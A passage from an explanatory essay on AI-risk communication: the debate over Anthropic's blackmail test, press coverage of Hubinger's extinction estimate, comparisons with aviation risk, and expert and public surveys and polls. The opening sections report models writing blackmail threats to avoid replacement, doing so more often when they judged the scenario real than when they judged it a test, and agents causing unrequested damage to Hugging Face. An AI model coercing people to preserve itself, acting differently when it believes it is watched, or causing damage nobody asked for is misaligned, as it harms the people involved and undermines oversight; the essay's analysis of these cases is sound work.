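Defenders of such tests reply that the tests are meant to reveal possible failures before they happen, just as carmakers crash cars into concrete walls even though ordinary drivers rarely do. Summerfield and colleagues anticipate a version of this argument and accept that anecdotes can draw attention to a worst case. But they compare a single striking result to a tennis player wrongly calling a ball out. You can't tell whether the player is cheating or made a mistake until you see whether it happens again.

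Both sides have a point, because different claims need different evidence. One clear case, even a contrived one, refutes the claim that safety training stops models from ever blackmailing anyone. The claim that AI systems will blackmail people to survive needs much more evidence, including some idea of how often the conditions arise. Road statistics show how often cars hit things at the speed of a crash test, but nobody has comparable statistics on how often AI agents come across an engineer's secrets.

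The models may have been only playing a part. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor whose character locks up dissidents on stage, which reveals nothing about what the actor would do at home. One of Anthropic's checks provides some evidence against this explanation. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 first state whether the situation was real or a test. The model blackmailed in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test. We might expect the opposite pattern if it had only been acting out a story. Still, what a model writes about its situation is weak evidence of what causes its behaviour.

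OpenAI's agents caused real harm when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack didn't involve blackmail or an attempt to avoid replacement, so it doesn't confirm the 2025 result, but it shows that a model can cause unrequested damage outside a fictional scenario.

The dispute over language is partly about convenience. Chess players say that a program "wants" to protect its queen, and everyone understands them. Summerfield and colleagues accept that such words are sometimes reasonable, but want researchers to use them only when evidence supports them. For example, to call a false statement a deception, a researcher should be able to show that the model had accurate information and still produced the falsehood. They criticise Anthropic for describing models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions in pursuit of their goals".

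The word "blackmail" describes something the model did, since it wrote a threat with a condition attached. But Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* also said that the model "isn't afraid to use" this ability. Researchers have tested in an experiment how such wording affects people's level of worry. It also suggests the wrong explanation. Like the man who had learned about AI from *Terminator 2*, a reader will picture a machine that fears death. The concern behind the test is instrumental convergence, which could lead a system to resist replacement without any fear.

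### "More than 10% within the next decade"

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that his post had more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

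News reports changed this estimate in several ways. A Reuters story in The Straits Times reported Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance but left out the words "I personally think". FOX LA's headline, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, made the chance sound like a fixed property of AI. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted him in full, but opened by saying that he and two others had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Coxon had written about the end of the decade, but Hubinger's estimate covered the ten years to 2036.

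*Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, by the writer Cal Newport, presents a forecast by one employee, Hubinger, as a threat from the whole company. Hubinger had made it easy to attribute the forecast to the company, since he wrote "we" in one sentence and "I" in the next.

GDN Online kept two details that clarify Hubinger's view. He called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about what AI might become if it began to improve itself. He didn't say how the deaths would happen. Millions of people became aware of the risk, and many probably became concerned, but they couldn't explain it from the estimate alone.

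Hubinger's figure measures his own confidence. He considers human extinction by 2036 more likely than correctly guessing a randomly chosen digit from 0 to 9, which has a 10% chance. He didn't calculate it from past cases, because there are none. The figure doesn't mean that one in ten AI systems is lethal, that a tenth of humanity will die, or that 10% of experts expect extinction. Nor does it mean a steady risk of about 1% a year, because he thinks the risk is low today and expects it to grow. "More than" sets no upper limit, so he might have had 11% or 40% in mind.

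A doctor who gives a patient a 10% chance of complications can point to hundreds of earlier operations. We can check a weather forecaster by counting how often it rained on the days she gave a 10% chance. We can't check Hubinger's estimate in either way. Humanity's survival to 2036 wouldn't prove him wrong, because he thought survival more likely than extinction. Axios wrote that these warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". That is true of the number, but people can still examine the reasons behind it. For example, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic has no reliable way to align a superintelligence, and people can examine whether anyone does.

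News reports can also easily compare Hubinger's figure with estimates of something different. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, called it close to the median of 10% that researchers surveyed in 2022 gave for a catastrophe from loss of control. The survey question had no deadline and covered a severe, permanent loss of human power as well as extinction. Hubinger's view is much more pessimistic, because he gave at least as high a probability to a narrower event within ten years.

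Axios attributes the public reaction to a difference in dialect. Inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but people outside hear a safety alarm, as if Boeing's head of safety had announced before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. This is a good reason not to read the number as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the public overreacted. Someone who sincerely says there is a one-in-ten chance that everyone will die is raising an alarm, and being unsure of the exact odds doesn't make it less alarming.

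### How lay readers understand probabilities

People misread probabilities even when the subject is the weather. In a 2005 study, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Meteorologists mean that it rains on about three in ten days with a forecast like this one. New York was the only city where most people chose that answer. Many people in the European cities thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the region. They understood the number but didn't know what it was a percentage of. It is even harder to work out what Hubinger's estimate is a percentage of, because there are no similar decades to count.

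Readers misunderstand probabilities more when they are given in words than in numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Very likely" means above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues had American volunteers read sentences from an IPCC report and say what probability they thought the scientists meant. Their answers were too close to 50%. They took "very likely" to mean well below 90% and "very unlikely" well above 10%, even when they could look up the official meanings. Their estimates were closer to those meanings when the sentence included the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Budescu's team found much the same in a study of more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, published in 2014.

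The IPCC classes a probability just over 10% as "unlikely", so a newspaper using its terms correctly could have run a headline saying that a leading safety researcher thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone in the next ten years. Few readers would guess that this headline and FOX LA's describe the same opinion. "Could", the word that Hubinger and most headline writers used, is even vaguer, because it can describe a one-in-a-million chance or a 50% chance.

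Budescu's results suggest that journalists should give probabilities in numbers as well as words. For AI, this could make a guess look like a measurement. The IPCC addresses that problem with a second scale, from very low to very high confidence, for the quality of the evidence and the level of agreement among experts. Using a similar scale, a journalist might report Hubinger's view as "more than 10%, with low confidence". No one seems to have tested whether this helps readers understand AI risk, and a second scale might further confuse people who already find one confusing.

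### The comparison with flying

Comparing a small probability with a familiar risk can give it meaning. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) compares the risk from AI with that of air travel. Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, reported a survey in which 94% of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. He wrote that expert forecasters consider AI at least 4,000 times riskier than flying, and that AI experts put the figure at 30,000. He likened the lower figure to five Dreamliner airliners crashing every day.

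He puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight and the number of people killed by flying at about 150 a year, and he cites forecasters who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. The first two figures are consistent, since airlines carry between four and five billion passengers a year. The five Dreamliners are consistent with them too. If five crashed each day with about 330 people on board each, they would kill some 600,000 people a year, which is 4,000 times 150.

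The article doesn't show how a 2% chance becomes 600,000 deaths a year. The natural method is to multiply the probability by the number of people who would die, then divide by the years until 2100. With 8 billion people and 75 years, a 2% chance that everyone dies comes to 160 million expected deaths, or about 2.1 million a year. That is 14,000 times aviation's annual death toll, rather than 4,000 times.

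The missing step is probably the definition of "catastrophe". The range of 2% to 12% matches a 2022 forecasting tournament, which defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The tournament's superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a catastrophe caused by AI about a 2.1% chance and extinction 0.38%. AI experts gave 12% and 3%. If extinction kills all 8 billion people and any lesser catastrophe kills 800 million, the superforecasters' numbers come to about 590,000 deaths a year, or 3,900 times as many as in aviation. The experts' numbers give 28,000 times as many. Both results are close to Noetel's figures, so he very likely did a similar calculation.

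The arithmetic behind the claim is therefore correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the estimate used. The table applies the same method to several other estimates, including Yann LeCun's. His has no deadline, so the calculation spreads it over the years to 2100.

| Estimate | Average deaths a year | Compared with aviation |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun: below 0.01% that everyone dies | Below 11,000 | Below 70 times |
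| 2% by 2100 that a tenth of humanity dies | 210,000 | 1,400 times |
| 2% by 2100 that everyone dies | 2.1 million | 14,000 times |
| 12% by 2100 that everyone dies | 12.8 million | 85,000 times |
| Hubinger: 10% within ten years that everyone dies | 80 million | 530,000 times |

Noetel wrote "at least 4,000" because he had started from the superforecasters' estimate, which was more cautious than the experts'. There is some reason to think it was too cautious. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the 169 forecasters stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. For example, the superforecasters had given AI a 9.3% chance of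 reaching the score it did on a mathematics test, and the experts had given it 21.4%. But forecasters who were wrong about how fast AI improves aren't necessarily wrong about how dangerous it is, and a sceptic like LeCun would still reject "at least".

The result also depends on the unit. Aviation has a formal limit as well as an accident record. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites the American rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of happening per flight-hour. If all of humanity were on a single plane that stayed in the air until 2100, that limit would allow a total risk of about 0.07%. A 2% risk would then be 30 times too high, instead of thousands of times. Regulators would surely want a stricter limit for a plane carrying 8 billion people, but accident statistics can't determine how much stricter, because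 that is a value judgement.

The Dreamliner comparison is more misleading than the number. Noetel wrote that this is the level of risk Australians "currently face", but the 600,000 deaths a year are a worldwide figure, averaged over 75 years, for a disaster that may never happen. Australia's share would be about 2,000 a year, or one Dreamliner every two months. The meaning of "catastrophe" has also changed in Noetel's own work. In the Delphi study he co-authored, a catastrophe could be a financial loss above $100 billion, as the University of Queensland (2026) announced that June, and the probability of such a loss can't be converted into plane crashes.

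It is also unclear whether Australians would insist on the aviation standard if it meant giving up large benefits. In the same survey, half rejected even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. This suggests that many of the others would accept that risk or weren't sure, although it is far higher than aviation allows.

The day after the article appeared, the university published a short version, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). It kept the figures 4,000 and 30,000 but left out the estimates of 2% to 12% and the year 2100, so its readers could not tell that a different estimate would have produced a different figure.

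## How the public's views compare with those of AI experts

Noetel's comparison with air travel set forecasters' estimates against the level of safety that Australians expect, so the two groups had answered different questions. Several surveys allow a fairer comparison because the public and people who research or build AI answered the same questions. On most of those questions, the public was gloomier about AI.

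### The Pew surveys

For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) at the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October.

| Answer | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
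| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| AI is more likely to benefit me than to harm me | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
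| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 57% | 55% |
| Worry that the government won't regulate AI enough | 56% | 58% |

The public and AI experts disagree widely on whether AI will be good for the country and for themselves, but they agree about misinformation, bias and weak regulation. *What Do You Think About AI?*, in Communications of the ACM, reports the figures on regulation and calls the wider difference in outlook "cavernous". Most of the experts expected AI to do good, and most also expected the government to regulate it too leniently. The experts and the public may have had different rules in mind, since a person who wants a ban on deepfakes and one who wants limits on the most powerful models could both answer that the government will be too lenient.

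The public is more likely than experts to expect AI to reduce the number of musicians, teachers and doctors. But about three-quarters of each group expect fewer cashiers, and experts are more likely to expect fewer truck drivers (62%, compared with 33% of the public).

There is no register of AI experts, so the Pew team listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024, found email addresses for those who lived in the United States, and asked them to confirm that their work related to AI. The conferences covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research, so the experts could include someone who studies the law on facial recognition as well as someone who trains models.

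The team adjusted the public's answers to match the adult population. It couldn't do the same for the experts, because there are no reliable figures on who AI experts are, so the results describe only those who replied. The mix of men and women among them affects the results, because 63% of the men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that about three-quarters of these experts were men. If half had been women, and each group's views had stayed the same, the figure would have been about 50%, still nearly three times the public's 17%.

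Pew has polled the public again since 2024, but it doesn't appear to have repeated the expert survey. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. About two-thirds said AI was advancing too fast, and 2% said too slowly. According to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026), 16% expected AI to be good for society and 40% expected it to be bad. The earlier survey's figure for good was 17%, but that question was about the United States instead of society, so the difference means little. Pew Research Center (2026) polled another 3,488 adults that June, but without a new expert survey, we can't tell whether the gap between the public and experts has grown or shrunk since the models of 2025 and 2026 came out.

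### How each group weighs risk and benefit

A person can dislike AI because they think it is dangerous, because they think it is useless, or because they care more about danger than about usefulness. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues tried to separate these reasons in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025). They wrote 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat", and gave each participant a random 15. Participants rated how likely each statement was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative overall, which the paper calls "value". The researchers also asked about the risk to society, but dropped those answers because they closely matched the ones on personal risk.

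The public sample was 1,100 people from a German survey panel, chosen to resemble the country's population. The 119 experts were academics, mostly in Germany, whom the team found through its own contacts, publicly listed email addresses and referrals. Fewer than half of them called themselves experts. Eleven said they had basic knowledge of AI and 51 said they were well informed.

Participants used six-point scales, which the team converted to run from −100 to +100:

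| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +25 | +13 |
| Personal risk | +19 | +35 |
| Usefulness | +15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

Even the experts' overall rating was slightly negative, but that doesn't mean they dislike AI. The average depends on which statements the team included, one of which was that AI destroys humanity, so the difference between the groups is more informative than either group's score.

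Brauner and colleagues then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each rating goes with the overall one. Rounded, their results were:

- Experts: value = −10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × usefulness
- Public: value = −4 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × usefulness

Among experts who find AI equally useful, those who rate its risks 10 points higher typically give it an overall value 2 points lower. Among members of the public, the difference is nearly 4 points. In both groups, rating AI's usefulness 10 points higher goes with an overall value 6 or 7 points higher. Usefulness therefore counts about three times as much as risk for experts, and about twice as much for the public.

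Brauner and colleagues emphasise this difference in weighting, but it can't explain why the public is gloomier overall. If we put the German public's average ratings of risk and usefulness into the experts' formula, we get about −20, almost exactly the public's own score. Experts give risk less weight, but their formula also starts from a lower number. The gap comes from how risky and how useful each group thinks these developments would be.

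The experts and the public mostly agreed on which developments would be better or worse than others, but not on job losses. The experts thought it slightly more likely than the public did that AI would destroy many jobs, but they rated this outcome about neutral (+3), while the public rated it negatively (−34). Both groups thought it would be bad if humans could no longer control AI, but the public leaned toward expecting this (+18) and the experts toward not expecting it (−24).

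Results for single statements are rough, because only about 25 experts rated each one and participants typically finished the whole survey, including 75 ratings, in under ten minutes. The experts rated the personal risk of AI destroying humanity at +31, far below the +74 for AI knowing everything about them. They presumably meant that extinction was unlikely, since an AI that killed everyone would harm them too. Other participants may instead have rated how bad an event would be if it happened. Brauner and colleagues write that the public felt more negative than experts about AI destroying humanity, but in their table the experts were more negative, at −81 compared with −43 for the public.

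### A gloomier pair of samples

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a smaller survey, conducted in 2025, of 76 practitioners (academics and industry professionals who work on AI) and 212 members of the public. In the survey, 46% of practitioners and 83% of the public said AI was currently having a negative effect on society. Over the longer term, such as the next ten years, 51% of practitioners and 77% of the public expected a negative effect.

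Both groups were much gloomier than Pew's. Only 33% of practitioners expected a positive effect in the long term, compared with 56% of the experts in the Pew survey. Recruitment probably explains much of the difference. Loakman and Lin found participants through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people fill in each other's surveys, and those with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to respond. Pew's figures are a much better guide to what the public thinks because it recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, though Loakman and Lin criticise it for using a standing panel. Even in Loakman and Lin's very different sample, practitioners were still the more positive group.

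On copyright, the same survey found that only 4% of the public thought companies should be able to train AI on publicly available material without its owners' explicit consent, compared with 31% of practitioners, although most practitioners were also opposed. Loakman and Lin point out that practitioners may have a conflict of interest, because free data can speed up their research and help their careers. The disagreement is about what companies owe to the people whose work they use, so knowing more about neural networks wouldn't settle it.

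### More worried, but expecting slower progress

In Loakman and Lin's survey, members of the public disliked AI more than practitioners did and rated its abilities lower. For example, 74% of public respondents strongly denied that AI can be creative, compared with 32% of practitioners.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute asked them when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert gave an even chance of this happening by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

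The groups' forecasts for the near future were much closer. At the start of the survey, the best model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half at that success rate. Experts expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the public expected 3 hours. The public's two forecasts are hard to reconcile, because they imply that task length would double in eight months and then take another decade to go from three hours to eight, which is less than one and a half further doublings. Most people have no reason to follow this test, so the public's answer of 2037 probably reflects a general feeling that very capable AI is far away.

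The experts may also have been too cautious. Before the survey closed, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached three hours and six minutes, close to what the experts expected by the end of the year.

The public expected less progress than experts did, but it was also less hopeful. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The public's figure is much higher than the 17% Pew found, perhaps because the institute's public panel consists largely of especially engaged participants from earlier research.

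Experts gave a higher chance of serious harm from AI than the public did in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median member of the public gave a 35% chance, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

These answers are consistent, because people can fear AI without thinking it is powerful. A nurse might work at a hospital that has bought software that makes mistakes in patient summaries, and her manager might plan to cut staff because of it. She may expect AI to remain mediocre for ten years and object to it for that reason. A biologist who expects AI to do a full day's work by 2030 may hope that it will help cure diseases and fear that it will help someone start an epidemic. If a pollster asks whether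 AI will be good for the country, the nurse will say no and the biologist may well say yes, even though the biologist may give a higher probability than the nurse that AI will cause a major disaster.

Many of the public's worries, like the nurse's, don't depend on AI advancing much further. Gottfried and colleagues found that about seven in ten Americans expect AI to make their personal information less secure. Asked what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI, about three in ten named chatbots, and only about one in ten named robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator*. Someone can also say that AI is moving too fast and still expect it to be unable to do eight-hour tasks until 2037, because "too fast" may mean faster than schools, employers or the law can adapt.

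### Which experts?

Safety researchers are a minority of AI experts and tend to be more alarmed than their colleagues. A study can therefore find experts more optimistic or more pessimistic than the public, depending on which experts it includes. Pew invited people who had spoken or published at AI conferences, and most of them expected AI to be good for the country. By contrast, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports forecasts of catastrophe from 272 experts, 269 of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years.

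A newspaper could accurately report that experts are far more optimistic about AI than the public and, a day later, that experts fear a catastrophe, because the two stories could draw on different kinds of expert. Readers might think the experts had changed their minds. They would be less confused if each story said what kind of expert had answered.

Neither safety researchers nor people who build AI are a neutral sample. Worried people may choose safety research, and people who find AI exciting have a reason to work on making it more capable. Asking only safety researchers whether AI is dangerous is a bit like asking only divorce lawyers whether marriage is risky, because they know a great deal about how it goes wrong but don't see typical couples. Asking only people who build AI has the opposite problem.

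Placing the public between ordinary AI experts and safety researchers on a single scale of worry would also be misleading. A member of the public who is very worried about losing her job and a safety researcher who is very worried about losing control of AI might tick the same box, but would want the government to do different things. No survey described here used the same questions for a representative public sample, AI experts in general and a separate group of safety researchers. Such a survey would need questions about particular harms, because answers to a general question about concern don't show which harms people are worried about.

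### Knowledge, stake or values

The public is gloomier about AI than AI experts in general are. Three common explanations are that experts know more, that they have more to gain, and that they care about different things.

AI researchers tend to hold a "deficit model" of the public, putting its distrust of AI down to poor understanding, according to a University College London survey reported in Communications of the ACM. If they were right, people should become more positive as they learn about AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to about half in 2026. Chatbot use rose from 33% to 49% between 2024 and 2026, but people did not become noticeably more hopeful. Adults under 30 were also more likely than older people to expect AI to harm them and society, although younger adults use chatbots more.

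People can hear about AI and use a chatbot without understanding the technology, so these results don't rule out the first explanation. Loakman and Lin's survey is a slightly better test, because 30% of its public respondents, about 60 people, worked in technology outside AI. Their answers did not differ significantly from the other public respondents' answers, but the group was so small that the survey could have detected only a large difference. Safety researchers are stronger evidence against the idea that knowledge makes people optimistic, because they also know the technology well and are more worried than their colleagues.

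People can also be less concerned about AI because they don't know how it is used. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Communications of the ACM about a survey of 3,513 UK adults. It found that 61% had heard of large language models such as ChatGPT, but only 18% knew that AI might help decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. In the same survey, Black and Asian respondents were more concerned than others about facial recognition in policing, a technology that Modhvadia says affects minorities disproportionately. Like the Cumbrian sheep farmers, these respondents may know things about its effects that a technical expert doesn't.

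Knowledge does seem a good explanation for the difference in forecasts. Whether AI can complete an eight-hour task by 2030 is a factual question, and people who follow the field are better placed to answer it. But a better forecast wouldn't necessarily make anyone more optimistic about AI. A programmer who had expected AI to do a day of her work by 2037 might well become more worried if she learned that it was likely to do so by 2030.

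The second explanation is that experts are optimistic because they benefit from AI. In the Pew survey, experts were three times as likely as the public to expect AI to benefit them personally. Their employers also seem to matter. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. However, someone who distrusts AI companies is less likely to apply to one, so this difference doesn't prove that a salary changes people's opinions.

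Money from the AI industry can't fully explain why experts are more hopeful about AI than the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic difference between the forecasts of people in industry and those of other experts. In the institute's 2026 survey, the most hopeful group was the superforecasters, who are selected for their record on geopolitical questions and not for working on AI. Almost 70% of them expected AI to have a positive effect, compared with 57.5% of the experts.

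However, people can have a stake in AI without working in the industry. A truck driver and a shareholder in a haulage company might agree that AI will replace drivers within ten years but disagree about whether that is good, because the driver would lose his wages and the shareholder would save on them. A similar difference in stakes might explain why the German experts rated the destruction of many jobs as neutral while the public rated it as clearly bad. The experts were also less inclined than the public to think AI would threaten their own careers.

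The third explanation is that experts and the public have different values. Answers about human relationships give this some support. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. In the Pew survey, 37% of experts were highly concerned about AI weakening human connection, compared with 57% of the public. Different people answered the two surveys, but experts may expect much the same loss as the public and mind it less. The dispute over copyright also looks like a difference in values, though practitioners' interests may influence it too.

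The two groups' values don't differ on every issue, since similar shares of experts and the public are highly concerned about bias. Experts also differ greatly among themselves. In the Pew survey, 36% of female experts expected AI to be good for the country, which put them closer to the public than to their male colleagues. These women may have had different values or experiences of the technology. They may also have worked in different fields, for example more often on ethics than engineering, in which case their knowledge could explain part of the gap.

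Knowledge probably explains much of the disagreement about how fast AI will progress, while stake and values seem to matter more for jobs and copyright. None of these surveys can show how much each contributes to the public's broader pessimism, because experts differ from the public in all three, and often in education, income and gender too. Researchers could learn more by comparing AI experts with, say, civil engineers and accountants of the same age, sex and income, and more still by following students from before they choose a field until several years into their careers. If those who went into AI were already more optimistic than their classmates, the field must attract optimists. If they became more optimistic only later, researchers could check whether their optimism rose with their knowledge or their income.

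## What polls about human extinction measure

Pew asked Americans whether AI would be good or bad for the country. In September 2026, after researchers from Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone, pollsters asked about human extinction. Politico reported that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University reported that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. The first poll measured perceived risk and the second measured concern, so the ten-point difference doesn't show that alarm rose between them.

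### Four polls in one month

Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the details of Politico's poll, which the London research firm Public First conducted. The Straits Times reported the results of a Reuters poll by the polling company Ipsos. The other two polls are CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), with the polling company YouGov, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The table paraphrases the four polls' questions about danger.

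| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September, 1,277 adults | Worry that AI companies haven't done enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry |
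| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September, adults nationwide | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Only Politico and Quinnipiac asked about the fate of humanity. Someone who worries about fraud or deepfakes could easily be among the 73% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll.

Politico asked people to judge a risk, while Quinnipiac asked how concerned they were about one, so a person can call the risk small and still be very concerned without contradiction. Suppose a woman gives extinction a 1% chance but lies awake over it because her children would die too. She would probably tell Politico that the risk is very small and tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned. Her neighbour gives it a 30% chance but rarely thinks about it because he expects it to be centuries away. He might call the risk significant and say that he isn't concerned.

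Quinnipiac's wording also made it easy to express concern, because it asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, and something can threaten survival without causing extinction. Its 73% consists of 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. The answer format also affects the results. In the spring, YouGov (2026) let 1,099 people tick any words that described their feelings about advances in AI, and 47% ticked "concerned". Someone who is slightly uneasy can easily leave that box empty, but on Quinnipiac's scale they have to choose between "somewhat concerned" and "not so concerned".

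### One result, several headlines

In Politico's poll, 17% of respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). The remaining 15% presumably didn't know. Depending on how a journalist grouped these answers, any of the following headlines would be accurate.

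| Answers counted | Share | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, significant or moderate | 63% | Most Americans see a risk that AI will destroy humanity |
| Almost certain or significant | 37% | Fewer than four in ten see a significant risk that AI will destroy humanity |
| Almost certain | 17% | One in six thinks AI will almost certainly destroy humanity |
| Moderate, very small or none | 48% | Nearly half say the risk from AI is moderate at most |

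The 26% who chose "moderate" determine whether there is a majority. People who haven't thought much about a subject often pick a middle option, so some of these answers may not reflect a considered judgement.

Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day". Strictly speaking, anyone who sees even a very small risk thinks AI could do this, so counting all of them would give an even higher figure. "Moderate" is no more precise than "could", so we can't compare it with Hubinger's "more than 10%".

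The cut-off also affects how partisan the issue looks. Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's voters were equally likely (17%) to call the destruction of humanity almost certain. Including those who saw a significant risk raises the shares to 34% of Trump voters and 43% of Harris voters.

Later reports changed the result further. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) said that about two-thirds "warn of moderate risk". It left out "at least", so people who thought extinction almost certain appeared to hold a milder view. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, in *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, reported that a third of respondents saw a moderate risk, but the figure was 26%. Landymore's headline calls the majority "terrified", but someone can choose "moderate risk" without being terrified. CBS similarly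 changed the result of its own poll. Its article says that most Americans *worry* AI models will harm people, but the title of a video by its polling director, Salvanto's *Most Americans think AI will harm humans, CBS News polling shows*, presents that worry as a prediction.

### Has the fear grown?

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", so its polls can show how opinion has changed. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% that November, and MarketingProfs reports that it was 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024. It rose again during 2025, according to YouGov.

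The ten-point fall by late 2024 is too large to be chance, and it happened while AI models were improving quickly. Concern may follow the news more closely than the technology. The April 2023 poll came less than two weeks after a widely reported open letter called for a pause in AI development, though the timing alone doesn't prove the letter raised concern.

In 2026, YouGov found that 41% of respondents were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That question also covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, so the result can't be compared directly with those from the original question. YouGov doesn't seem to have published new results for the original question since the warnings of September 2026.

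Other pollsters' results suggest that much of the fear is older than those warnings. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported a May 2023 poll, taken six months after ChatGPT came out. In the same poll, 22% disagreed that AI could threaten civilisation and 17% were unsure, according to Tech Newsday's *Over two-thirds of Americans wary of AI threats* (2023). In 2025, Government Technology reported that 58% feared AI "could risk the future of humankind". Politico's 63% is close to both the 61% and the 58%, so it is weak evidence that the September warnings changed many minds.

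Broader opinions of AI barely changed that month. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Reuters/Ipsos found that a record 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, but that rise is within the poll's margin of error.

A lower figure for extinction came out in October. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction in a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. Politico's 63%, from a few weeks earlier, includes people who saw a moderate risk and ABC's 33% doesn't, so the gap doesn't show that fear halved. ABC's figure is close to the 37% who told Politico that the risk was significant or worse.

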